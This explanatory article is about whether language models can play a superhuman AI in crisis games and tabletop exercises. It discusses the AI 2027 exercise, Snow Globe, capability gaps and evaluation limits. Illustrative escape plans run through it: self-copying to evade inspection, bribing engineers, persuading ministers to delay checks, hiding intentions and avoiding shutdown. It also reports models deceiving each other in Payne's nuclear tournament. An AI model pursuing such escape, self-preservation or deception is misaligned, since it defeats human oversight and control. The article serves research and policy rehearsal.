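# Language models standing in for superhuman AI in crisis games

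## Crisis games and the part of the AI

A crisis game is an exercise in which players act as decision-makers and respond, round by round, to an unfolding emergency. Armed forces, ministries and companies use such games to rehearse the decisions they would face in a real one. The seated, discussion-based kind is called a tabletop exercise. The emergency may be a war, but Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, also count political crises, disaster responses and technology problems among the subjects of wargames, a word they use for any reality-based game of decision-making with at least one human player.

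Hogan and Brennen also distinguish between quantitative and qualitative wargames. In a quantitative wargame, the rules list the possible moves and fix their consequences, much as in a board game. In a qualitative one, players describe in words what they would do, and any action possible in real life is allowed. The split goes back at least to the 1950s, when two divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed rival versions of a Cold War game, one of each kind. Most tabletop exercises are qualitative, as are the games about AI described here.

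Such games have become more common as governments and companies have begun to worry about advanced AI. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) reports in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and academics. These games often include a part that older crisis games lacked, the AI role, which represents the powerful AI system regardless of who or what plays it. A retired general can play a general tolerably well, but no human player can do the same for a system assumed to be more capable than everyone at the table. Designers have therefore begun to consider using a stand-in, a present-day language model that plays the AI role in place of a more capable system. The stand-in's usefulness depends on how much the capability gap matters, meaning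 the difference in ability between the stand-in and the system it represents.

### How a round runs

One example is an exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. It was developed alongside *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. According to the group's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours, suits 8 to 14 people, and has been run more than 30 times, with players including AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers, and China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and is running its own copy. The designers chose that moment because they consider it the last one at which their forecast is anywhere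 near robust.

Another version opens in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice for a local session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists the parts: the US government, a leading AI company (with separate players for its leadership and its safety team), China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and represents one to three months. Players should act as their character realistically would, given what that character knows and wants.

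In an open-ended game, the adjudicator is the person, group or model that decides what happens when a player attempts something. In the Montréal session, the facilitator does this under the name "Reality", plays the rest of the world as well, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Suppose the AI's player announces that the system will copy itself to servers abroad, while the company's safety team announces an inspection of all outgoing traffic. The two plans cannot both succeed, so the facilitator has to judge how likely the copy is to get past the inspection, roll if the outcome is uncertain, and tell the players what the world looks like when the next round begins.

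Dice also determine the AI's goals, because the designers hold that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system the goals its makers intend. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI in a session of about a dozen people, began by rolling for his character's values. He got an AI that was not evil but would put its own preservation ahead of doing right by humanity. In one variant of the exercise, the possible goals include some that match human interests, some that do not, and mixtures of the two.

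The dice rolled at the start do not determine how well the AI pursues its goals. Under the rules, the AI becomes more capable every round, including at training even more powerful systems. The abilities of the person playing it stay the same, so the AI's growth depends on what the players agree to believe about the character and what the facilitator lets it achieve.

Most runs end with the development of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, which follows human intentions in some runs but not in others. The AI Futures Project reports cyberattacks in every run, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a third world war in a few. These outcomes are poor evidence about the future, partly because the players are improvising. *AI 2027* also drew on more than a dozen earlier tabletop exercises, and later players start from the world those exercises helped to shape, so agreement between the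 games and the scenario is partly built in. The group makes the more modest claim that the exercise has helped its own thinking and that of many participants.

### Three ways to fill the AI role

The oldest solution is to have nobody play the AI. The designers script its actions in advance as a series of events, which wargamers call "injects", and the facilitator announces them during the game. RAND used a scenario of this kind in its *Infinite Potential* series, where participants formed a mock National Security Council committee and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A script can have the AI do anything the designers choose, and every group of players faces the same events, which makes their responses comparable. The drawback is that the AI cannot react to what the players do. If they find a clever countermeasure, the next event still happens as written unless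 the facilitator rewrites it on the spot.

A human player solves that problem because they can notice the countermeasure and change plans. They can also bargain, mislead and wait, which covers much of what designers want from a hostile or half-hostile AI. But the AI is then limited to the ideas and pace of one person, whose skill and mood vary between sessions. Adler, who has played the AI, says his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's.

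A language model can react too, and a designer can run the same model through the same opening as often as the budget allows. Models have more often been given other roles, though. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* describes a project in which four models play the four companies that built them, competing for computing power, capital and influence. No model plays the AI the companies are racing to build. Elsewhere, models have played hostile governments. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame about the defence of the Arctic, warns that AI modelling of an adversary can produce highly rationalised behaviour that leaves out leaders' psychology and political volatility. This criticism concerns states, and it may matter less when a model plays an AI, because designers have less reason to want wounded pride or domestic politics in that role. But the report is not evidence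 that a model plays a rogue AI well.

### Snow Globe and the planned online game

Software already exists that can put a language model in any role in a crisis game. Snow Globe is an open-source program for running text-based qualitative games, built by Hogan and Brennen at IQT Labs, part of the investment organisation In-Q-Tel. It has three kinds of agent. A "control" moderates and adjudicates, "players" state what they would do, and "teams" collect the answers of several players and have a designated leader merge them into one. A language model or a human can act as the control or as any player, and humans take part through a web page that displays the text the model would otherwise have received. A designer could therefore put one model among ten human players, or the reverse, and have either a model or a human adjudicate.

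The program keeps a running record of the game and gives each player that record, a role prompt (an instruction telling a model whom to play and what that character is like), and a question about what actions to take. Players can hold different, incomplete records, which allows for secrets. The control then receives the players' plans and an instruction to combine them into a coherent account of the next month. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make the model add riots and accidents that no player had ordered. When adjudication went wrong, the model usually repeated itself from one move to the next or invented plans that the players had never stated. Inventing plans would be a serious fault in a game with an AI role, because a control that made up the AI's moves would in effect be playing the AI.

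Hogan and Brennen tried the program on two cases. In one, a model played the management of a technology company whose chess-playing robot had broken a child's finger. The game ran in under a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for a small group. In the other, two models led fictional countries in a dispute over a province, with role prompts that made each leader either a dove or a hawk. In 20 runs of each pairing, armed conflict broke out once between two doves, 4 times between a dove and a hawk, and 14 times between two hawks. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw frequencies. The results do show that a role prompt can change a character's goals, but they don't show whether it can make the character better at achieving them, because neither country was meant to be more capable and conflict is not a measure of skill.

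Snow Globe was later used to give human players AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports on an April 2025 game, run jointly with the CIA, in which six people worked through a geopolitical crisis with assistants of differing temperaments. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, but the group was very small. A finding from the team's earlier tests is more useful here. Mistral 7B, a small model, kept drifting towards diplomatic negotiation even where this was out of character, and the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. Brennan and colleagues conclude that larger models often capture a character's nuances more faithfully. Both models are now old and neither was playing an AI, but a model standing in for a superhuman AI may also be too agreeable for the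 part, quite apart from whether it is clever enough. IQT Labs' *Snow Globe* code repository has been read-only since March 2026, so anyone who wants to build on it must start from a copy.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project advertised for a developer to build an online version of its exercise, with the eventual aim of reaching millions of players. Language models could play the other characters, which would remove the need for a facilitator. That version does not seem to have appeared, and the group's *About Us* page offers only the facilitated exercise. The advertisement did not say who would play the AI. If the human player chose to be the president or a company chief, a model would presumably play the AI, and perhaps act as adjudicator too. Another group has released a smaller exercise, described in *Rehearsing the Future*, which is free, AI-powered and designed for a single player. It is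 about election misinformation and does not include a superhuman AI.

### What "more capable" can mean

Designers may mean quite different things when they say that the AI in their game is more capable than any human, and a stand-in can provide some of these capabilities more easily than others.

One advantage of a superhuman AI is speed. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than its opponents can revise its plan many times before they finish a single meeting. A language model already has some of this advantage over a human player, as the one-minute game at IQT Labs suggests, and a designer can add more by giving the AI several moves for each human move. Another advantage is the ability to do more at once. A real system could run as thousands of copies, with some writing software while others negotiate with ministers. A single human player can only summarise such activity ("my copies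 are also working on the banks"), but a designer can run a model many times in parallel and merge the results with something like Snow Globe's teams.

Playing the AI also takes skill at choosing plans, which means seeing where each available action will lead and picking one that works against opponents who are trying to stop it. More time or more staff would not obviously make up for a lack of this skill. A mediocre chess player given a week for each move plays somewhat better but is still mediocre in most positions, and a hundred mediocre players still have to recognise the good move when one of them proposes it. This is the hardest part of the capability gap to close, and people who disagree about stand-ins mostly disagree about how much a crisis game depends on this skill.

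Describing a superior mind is much easier than playing as well as one, so the difficulty of playing one is easy to overlook. A novelist who cannot play chess can write that the heroine found a brilliant sacrifice on the thirtieth move, but a player has to find the sacrifice to beat a strong opponent. Similarly, a language model can write fluently in the voice of a superintelligence while its actual plan is one that a competent security officer would foil. A chess game would expose the difference at once, but in a crisis game an adjudicator decides whether a move works, and may accept the description. If the AI's player says "I persuade the minister" and the adjudicator accepts this, the minister is persuaded without anyone having to compose the argument.

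Chess also has a way of putting a number on superiority. The Elo rating is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With equal ratings, *d* is 0 and the formula gives one half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. These numbers are meaningful because they are based on many games played under the same rules, with results that do not depend on anyone's opinion.

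Crisis games have no such rating. The players and openings change from session to session, and often there is no agreed way to say who won. Software could supply the repetitions, since a program like Snow Globe can play the same crisis hundreds of times, but a rating built on those runs would measure success as judged by whoever adjudicated them. The designers of a crisis game therefore stipulate the capability gap rather than measure it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts an exercise based on *AI 2027* in which the players shut down the rogue AI internationally. This took them a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, perhaps by social engineering or hacking. They may well have been right, but they reached that verdict by discussing what a superintelligence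 could do, and they took the size of its advantage as a premise.

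## The view that a weaker model understates the threat

A designer could let a language model play the superhuman AI and see how far it gets, instead of deciding the AI's advantage in advance. The objection is that a model weaker than the system it represents will probably achieve less. The players may then beat the model and wrongly conclude that they could contain a superhuman AI.

### Choosing among plans

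Suppose a player thinks of a set of plans, estimates each plan's chance of success, and picks the one with the highest estimate. A stronger player thinks of more plans and estimates their chances more accurately. Either difference can make the weaker player lose.

Suppose a stand-in plays a character that wants to escape from a company's servers, and it thinks of three plans. It gives bribing an engineer a 30% chance of success, copying itself to rented machines 40%, and talking a minister into delaying an inspection 20%. The true chances are 10%, 15% and 25%. The stand-in picks the rented machines, so it has a 15% chance of success. A better judge of the same plans would pick the minister and have a 25% chance. A player who also thought of a fourth plan with a true chance of 60%, and recognised how good it was, would pick that one. Of the 45-point gap between the stand-in's choice and the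 fourth plan, 10 points come from bad estimates and 35 from not thinking of the fourth plan.

Considering more plans does not necessarily lead a player to choose a better one. If its estimates of the plans are poor, it may pick an added plan that only looks good. More plans can never hurt a player with perfect estimates, because its original choice is still available.

### From a rejected story to Deep Blue

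The argument began as a problem for novelists. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, sold an early story about artificially raised intelligence, "Bookworm, Run!", and later tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected the idea: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the story in *True Names and Other Dangers*, and *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI theory, quotes the passage at length. He concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile.

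In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers were running into "an opaque wall across the future" as superhuman intelligence began to seem close. He explained in an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, that he got around this by inventing a galaxy with regions where such intelligence is impossible, so he could set stories there.

Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's verdict silly, since he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. That is a fair point about describing a superhuman mind, but the player standing in for the AI in a crisis game has to come up with the AI's actual plan.

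Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, turned Vinge's remark into a claim about prediction. His *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a weaker player could always predict Deep Blue's next move, that player could make the same move and play as well as Deep Blue. A weaker player must therefore sometimes fail to predict what Deep Blue will do. The exception is games so simple and closed that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses, but open-ended crisis games are very unlike these.

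The conclusion is only that the weaker player can't *always* predict the stronger one. It may still get most moves right. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who has modelled how often people's chess moves agree with a computer's, points out in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* that agreement on a move that clearly stands out means much less than agreement where many moves are nearly equal. Any competent player recaptures a queen, for example. A stand-in may likewise be right to have a rogue AI copy itself, hide and acquire money, yet miss the one unobvious step that decides the outcome. A high rate of plausible moves would therefore be poor evidence that the stand-in is playing the part well.

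*Vingean uncertainty* also shows how a plausible stand-in could go wrong, using an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn, the observer has the same expectations of both opponents, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, the move probably has some advantage that the observer missed, but the same move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

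A language model that makes whatever moves a superintelligence would plausibly make risks playing like RandomBlue. Its moves might each satisfy the participants but together achieve nothing. The facilitator also has trouble interpreting the stand-in's odd moves. It would be sensible to suspect hidden merit in an odd move by a real superhuman system, but a stand-in hasn't shown the ability that would justify that suspicion.

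### What a win and a failure show

People who hold this view treat the stand-in's performance as a lower bound on the threat. If the stand-in finds a plan that would work, the danger exists, because a more capable system could presumably find it too. A more capable system might also find a plan where the stand-in finds none, so the stand-in's failure doesn't rule out the danger.

Testers of AI models face a similar asymmetry. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a system's capabilities but not upper bounds. Success shows that a model can complete a task, but failure may only mean that the testers used it badly. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Another team gave the same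 model a better harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated attempts. It then exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

Barnett and Thiergart's evidence comes from tests of models, not from crisis games. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, so they aren't independent support for his outlook. But there is more reason for caution in a game than in their example, because GPT-4 Turbo's first score was misleading about that same model, whereas a game designer using a stand-in is drawing conclusions about a different, more capable system. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluations can reliably forecast what future systems will do, because dangerous abilities may appear without the milder precursors that testers watch for.

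How little a failure shows depends on how likely the stand-in was to succeed. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50% chance that the scenario leaves the AI a winning plan, and let *f* be the chance that the stand-in would find such a plan if there were one. If the stand-in fails, the probability that a winning plan exists is

P(plan exists | failure) = (1 − *f*) / (2 − *f*)

If *f* is 0.9, the designer's 50% falls to about 9%, which is reassuring, but if *f* is 0.1, it falls only to about 47%. The plans that matter most here are those that a superhuman system would see and a present-day model would not, and for these *f* is low by definition. Repeating the game helps only if the stand-in tries different things, because a model that never considers a certain kind of plan will miss it in every run.

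The formula assumes that the adjudicator never approves a plan that would fail in reality. If one unworkable plan in ten gets through, with *f* still at 0.1, a win by the stand-in raises the designer's estimate from 50% to only about 66%. A lenient adjudicator can therefore make the supposed floor much less reliable. Designers can ask security specialists after the session whether a winning plan would work, but they can't check a plan that nobody thought of.

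A win is also limited evidence because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a capability shown in one setting may not carry over to another. A stand-in that writes "I compromise the backup servers" has shown that it can think of the plan, and specialists may confirm that the plan is sound, but neither shows that any AI system could carry it out.

### How well people and models have played

Human players face the same limit, as Adler admitted about his own plans when he played the AI. The AI character grows more capable each round, but a human or a language model with fixed abilities does not, so the gap is widest near the end, when the winner is usually decided. If the view is right, games with either kind of player will understate the threat from the AI most in the last rounds, and replacing the human with a model is a mistake only if the model plays worse than the human.

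There was some evidence in 2025 that models would play worse than good human strategists. Yin, Xu and colleagues (*WGSR-Bench*, 2025) tested language models with material from MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargaming platform that holds records of more than 400,000 battles. They also built an agent that could fight battles, using a model from the Chinese company Zhipu to choose the strategy and hand-written rules to turn it into detailed plans. The agent played 16 scenarios against two demonstration opponents, one red and one blue. Its average win rate ranged from 5% in the worst scenario to 65% in the best two. Across all scenarios, it won about 19% of its games against red and 63% against blue. In six scenarios it never beat red.

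Yin and colleagues conclude that the strategic reasoning of language models was at an early stage. The win rates alone are weak support for such a general claim, because they come from one model in one preliminary agent. They also depended heavily on the opponent and the side. In one scenario, the agent lost every game against red and won every game against blue, so the win rates may reflect the scenarios as much as the model's skill.

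The written part of the benchmark covered more models and compared them with about 150 human volunteers at different levels of expertise. On questions that asked for a plan or a decision, elite strategists, including national-level players and military instructors, scored 92.3 out of 100. Experts scored 80.7 and average participants 45.0. The best model, GPT-4.1, fell between them at 60.0. However, a language model did the scoring and gave marks for clear and logical writing as well as for predicting consequences, so a plan could score well without having beaten an opponent.

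The models did worse at reading opponents. The task was to infer an opponent's attitude to risk and reward from its past moves, or to predict its next move from a description of that attitude. Even the least experienced group of volunteers scored 77.9, against 49.1 for DeepSeek R1, the best of the three models tested. DeepSeek R1 scored only 31.1 when predicting the moves of a risk-seeking opponent. This skill matters for the AI role because one of a rogue AI's main advantages is being able to predict how people will react, such as a frightened minister.

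All of these results concern models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, playing battlefield games with units on a map. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to a stand-in chosen in late 2026. The argument still holds as models improve, because a stand-in is by definition weaker than the system it represents. But better models raise *f*, and therefore the value of a failed attempt. A model may also fail for reasons largely unrelated to strategy, such as restraint learned in safety training.

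### Predicting the loss without the moves

People who can't predict a chess engine's moves can still predict that it will beat them. Yudkowsky himself makes this point in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, where he compares playing Kasparov to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict each turn but is confident about where the car will end up. A designer might therefore conclude that a crisis game doesn't need a brilliant stand-in, because the facilitator can simply announce that the AI has won.

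The players in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* reasoned this way when they agreed that the AI would probably win despite their shutdown. They believed it could win by a method they would never think of.

But predicting that the stronger side will win requires knowing what it wants and having good reason to think it can get it. Both are known in chess but not in a crisis. Kasparov's record was good reason to expect him to win from an equal position, but nobody would expect him to win with a king and two pawns against a full set of pieces. A rogue AI hiding on a few computers may be in a similar position, with great skill and very little to use it on. The exercise was meant partly to explore whether skill makes up for such a handicap, and announcing that the AI wins assumes the answer. It also leaves the officials at the table with nothing to practise, because they don't learn which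 of their defences failed.

Designers can take a middle course by predicting the AI's intermediate aims but not its exact moves. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an alien machine whose purpose is unknown. An engineer who found superconducting cables inside could still tell that they carried electricity efficiently. Yudkowsky connects this with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means. A stand-in could therefore credibly play an AI that seeks computing power and avoids being switched off, whatever its final goal. The players could then rehearse against those aims, but they would still not face the cleverest way of achieving them.

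### More time and hindsight

Novelists can write characters who seem cleverer than their creators, and some of their methods might work for a stand-in. Arbital lists three from Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters. A novelist can plant a useful object in an early chapter for the hero to find later, choose only puzzles the hero can solve, and declare that a good-sounding idea works, though many such ideas fail in real life. Novelists can also take longer to think, and the science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

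Designers have the same advantages as a novelist when they write a scripted event. They can decide in February that the company's backup system has a flaw, and in May have the AI exploit it within an hour of play. A stand-in that plays live has fewer of these advantages. It can think for longer than its character would, which may improve its plans. But it has no hindsight, because the other players have not yet decided what to do, whereas a novelist decides what the hero does as well as the villain. If the designers tell the stand-in about the flaw in advance, or the adjudicator approves its ideas generously, the AI will do better in the game, but only because they have supplied what the stand-in lacked.

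Extra time also can't replace every kind of ability. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years of dog life would ever arrive at a human insight. A stand-in given extra time is like the fast mind. An objection in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* suggests that unlimited time could close the gap completely, because a person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and predict every move. But that person would just be running Deep Blue's program very slowly, and nobody has the program of a superhuman AI that doesn't exist yet.

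Still, speed alone may be enough to rehearse some of the dangers that interest designers. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. A week for the guards would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to find "helpful advice" that would lead to release. Vinge thought this made confinement hopeless, even without strong superhumanity. If he was right, a weaker model given plenty of time could represent an AI's escape from its developer fairly well, even if it could not represent what a strongly superhuman system would do afterwards.

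### Opponents who also fall short

The people playing the governments and companies may also be less capable than the institutions they represent. In Adler's session, one man played the entire AI safety ecosystem, and the president and chief of staff had none of the departments that would brief their real counterparts. RAND's participants represented senior officials, who would have staff, classified information and more than an afternoon. Real officials would also face turf wars and slow procurement, however, which a friendly group around a table may skip.

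The outcome depends on the difference in strength between the two sides, as in the Elo formula. Suppose, for illustration, that a real AI would have a rating of 3200 and real institutions 2800. The AI's expected score is then about 0.91. If the stand-in plays at 2400 and the human players at 2000, the expected score is the same, although both sides are much weaker. If the humans play at 2700, the AI's expected score drops to about 0.15 and the game badly understates the threat. If they play at 1800, it rises to about 0.97 and the game overstates the threat.

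The stand-in's weakness alone therefore doesn't show that the AI will win too rarely. The direction of the error depends on how far the model and the human players each fall short of what they represent, and nobody has measured either gap. A win for the AI is also weaker evidence of a real threat, because a plan that defeats a dozen people in half an hour might fail against a national cybersecurity agency. Even a balanced game leaves out the plans that neither side is good enough to find, just as two evenly matched but weak chess players may never reach the kind of position that decides games between masters.

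The strength of the human side also depends on which other AI systems are helping it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* notes that the players had shut down every AI that might have competed with the rogue AI, and that this did not help them. Giving the humans capable AI assistants, expert staff and a week for each round will make their side more realistic. But if the same mediocre model still plays the rogue AI, the game as a whole may become more misleading, because the humans will win more often against an opponent that has not improved.

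## The view that present-day models are strong enough for the part

Whether a model is too weak to play the rogue AI depends on how capable the designers want that AI to be. The two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise open in April 2027 and January 2028, before anyone has built a superintelligence. A strong model from 2026 is much closer to the AI at the start of either version than to the system that most runs end with. Someone can therefore hold that present-day models are strong enough for the first few rounds while conceding that no model could play a superintelligence.

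Those rounds also give the players the most choices to practise. The AI still runs on its developer's computers, and the company can still inspect it or switch it off. To escape that control, the AI mostly has to influence people. It may need to talk an engineer into approving a change, guess how the safety team will respond, and hide its intentions. None of this requires technology that doesn't exist yet. The stand-in's chance of finding a winning plan if there is one (*f* in the earlier formula) should therefore be higher at the start of the game than at the end, and the designer should learn more from its failures.

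A designer could go further and set the game in the present, with a rogue AI like the ones companies already run. The model would then play the role of a system no more capable than itself.

### Persuading people by text

The evidence is strongest for persuasion. A team from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and two other universities compared models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or a model, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics,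 and the researchers measured how much further the other groups' ratings moved.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The best of them could win up to £1,000, and the debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They also chose the topics and had three weeks' notice. A third experiment added professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI still led every group:

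| Human persuaders | Shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching. They had practised against the AI, read its instructions and seen what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

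The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

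How persuasive the stand-in is therefore depends largely on how the game designer has its words reach the players. If they read its messages on a screen, it keeps the advantage of being able to say a lot. If a facilitator reads out a short summary, it may be no more persuasive than a champion debater, though that is still more persuasive than most people who might otherwise play the AI. Players with staff to check the AI's claims may also resist it better than participants who were on their own.

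The experiments still differ from a crisis game. The participants were volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger, and they gave up nothing by agreeing, except in the donation experiment. An engineer who suspects that an AI is trying to escape has much more reason to refuse. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That hardly matters in a crisis lasting a week, but in a game whose rounds each represent up to three months, the AI might have to win over the same minister more than once.

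### Forecasting what happens next

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants in the forecasting platform's contest had predicted real events, such as the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth. One man in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat the entries of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. A crisis-game designer could afford a similar effort.

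The Cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Stricter comparisons suggest that the best systems now roughly match top humans. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several systems on a par with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Metaculus also compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasters over the summer. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals, however, ranked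 above every individual AI.

A stand-in needs a somewhat different kind of forecast. To choose between bribing an engineer and lobbying a minister, it has to estimate what would happen if it did each one. Forecasters call these conditional questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around 2025 and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article thought that AI systems were still worse at them than top superforecasters, and would not say whether the systems were better than an average smart person. The Cup result is therefore good evidence that a stand-in can follow a developing crisis, but much weaker evidence that it can choose the right way to intervene.

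The best forecasting systems also use harnesses built for forecasting, some of which combine models from several companies. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems, so a game designer who uses an ordinary model without such a harness should expect somewhat poorer forecasts than the tournament results suggest.

### Payne's nuclear crisis tournament

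A player in a crisis has to forecast and deceive at the same time, against an opponent doing the same. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested models under these conditions in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a feared first strike. Twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine had only a 40-turn limit.

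On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility. It then forecast the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was. Finally, it announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. It chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave the options values from −95 to 1000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Both sides moved at once, so each had to anticipate the other. Territory shifted towards the side that acted more forcefully, and a large enough lead ended the game. Accidents occasionally pushed a nuclear-level action one to three steps higher, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

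The models deceived each other often. Gemini's actions matched its announcements on only half of its turns, Claude's on 72% and GPT-5.2's on 75%. When Claude took low-level actions, they matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. When it took actions in the middle of the escalation ladder, they went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see a record of its recent announcements and actions, but they did not adapt. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then ordered multiple nuclear strikes just before the deadline. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 planned the surprise or reacted to the prospect of losing.

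Payne emphasises that nobody instructed the models to deceive. But the design invited deception, since the models chose an announcement and an action separately, and one leader's profile described him as cunning and unpredictable. Payne responds to the general worry about such cues by arguing that every model played both leaders and kept its own habits as either one.

The models were usually good at predicting each other. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149, on a ladder more than a thousand points long. Their worst mistakes tended to come at decisive moments. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models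 but only two of its six games with deadlines, while GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight with deadlines.

At least one side signalled a willingness to use nuclear weapons in every game. By Payne's count, 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use and 76% reached threats of strategic strikes. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level:

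| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. The figures for tactical use may also overstate actual strikes, because Payne counts every action from a limited strike upwards, including two that are threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

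These rates look very different from those in a larger test of single decisions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a state should do in 76 escalation scenarios, with many variations. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

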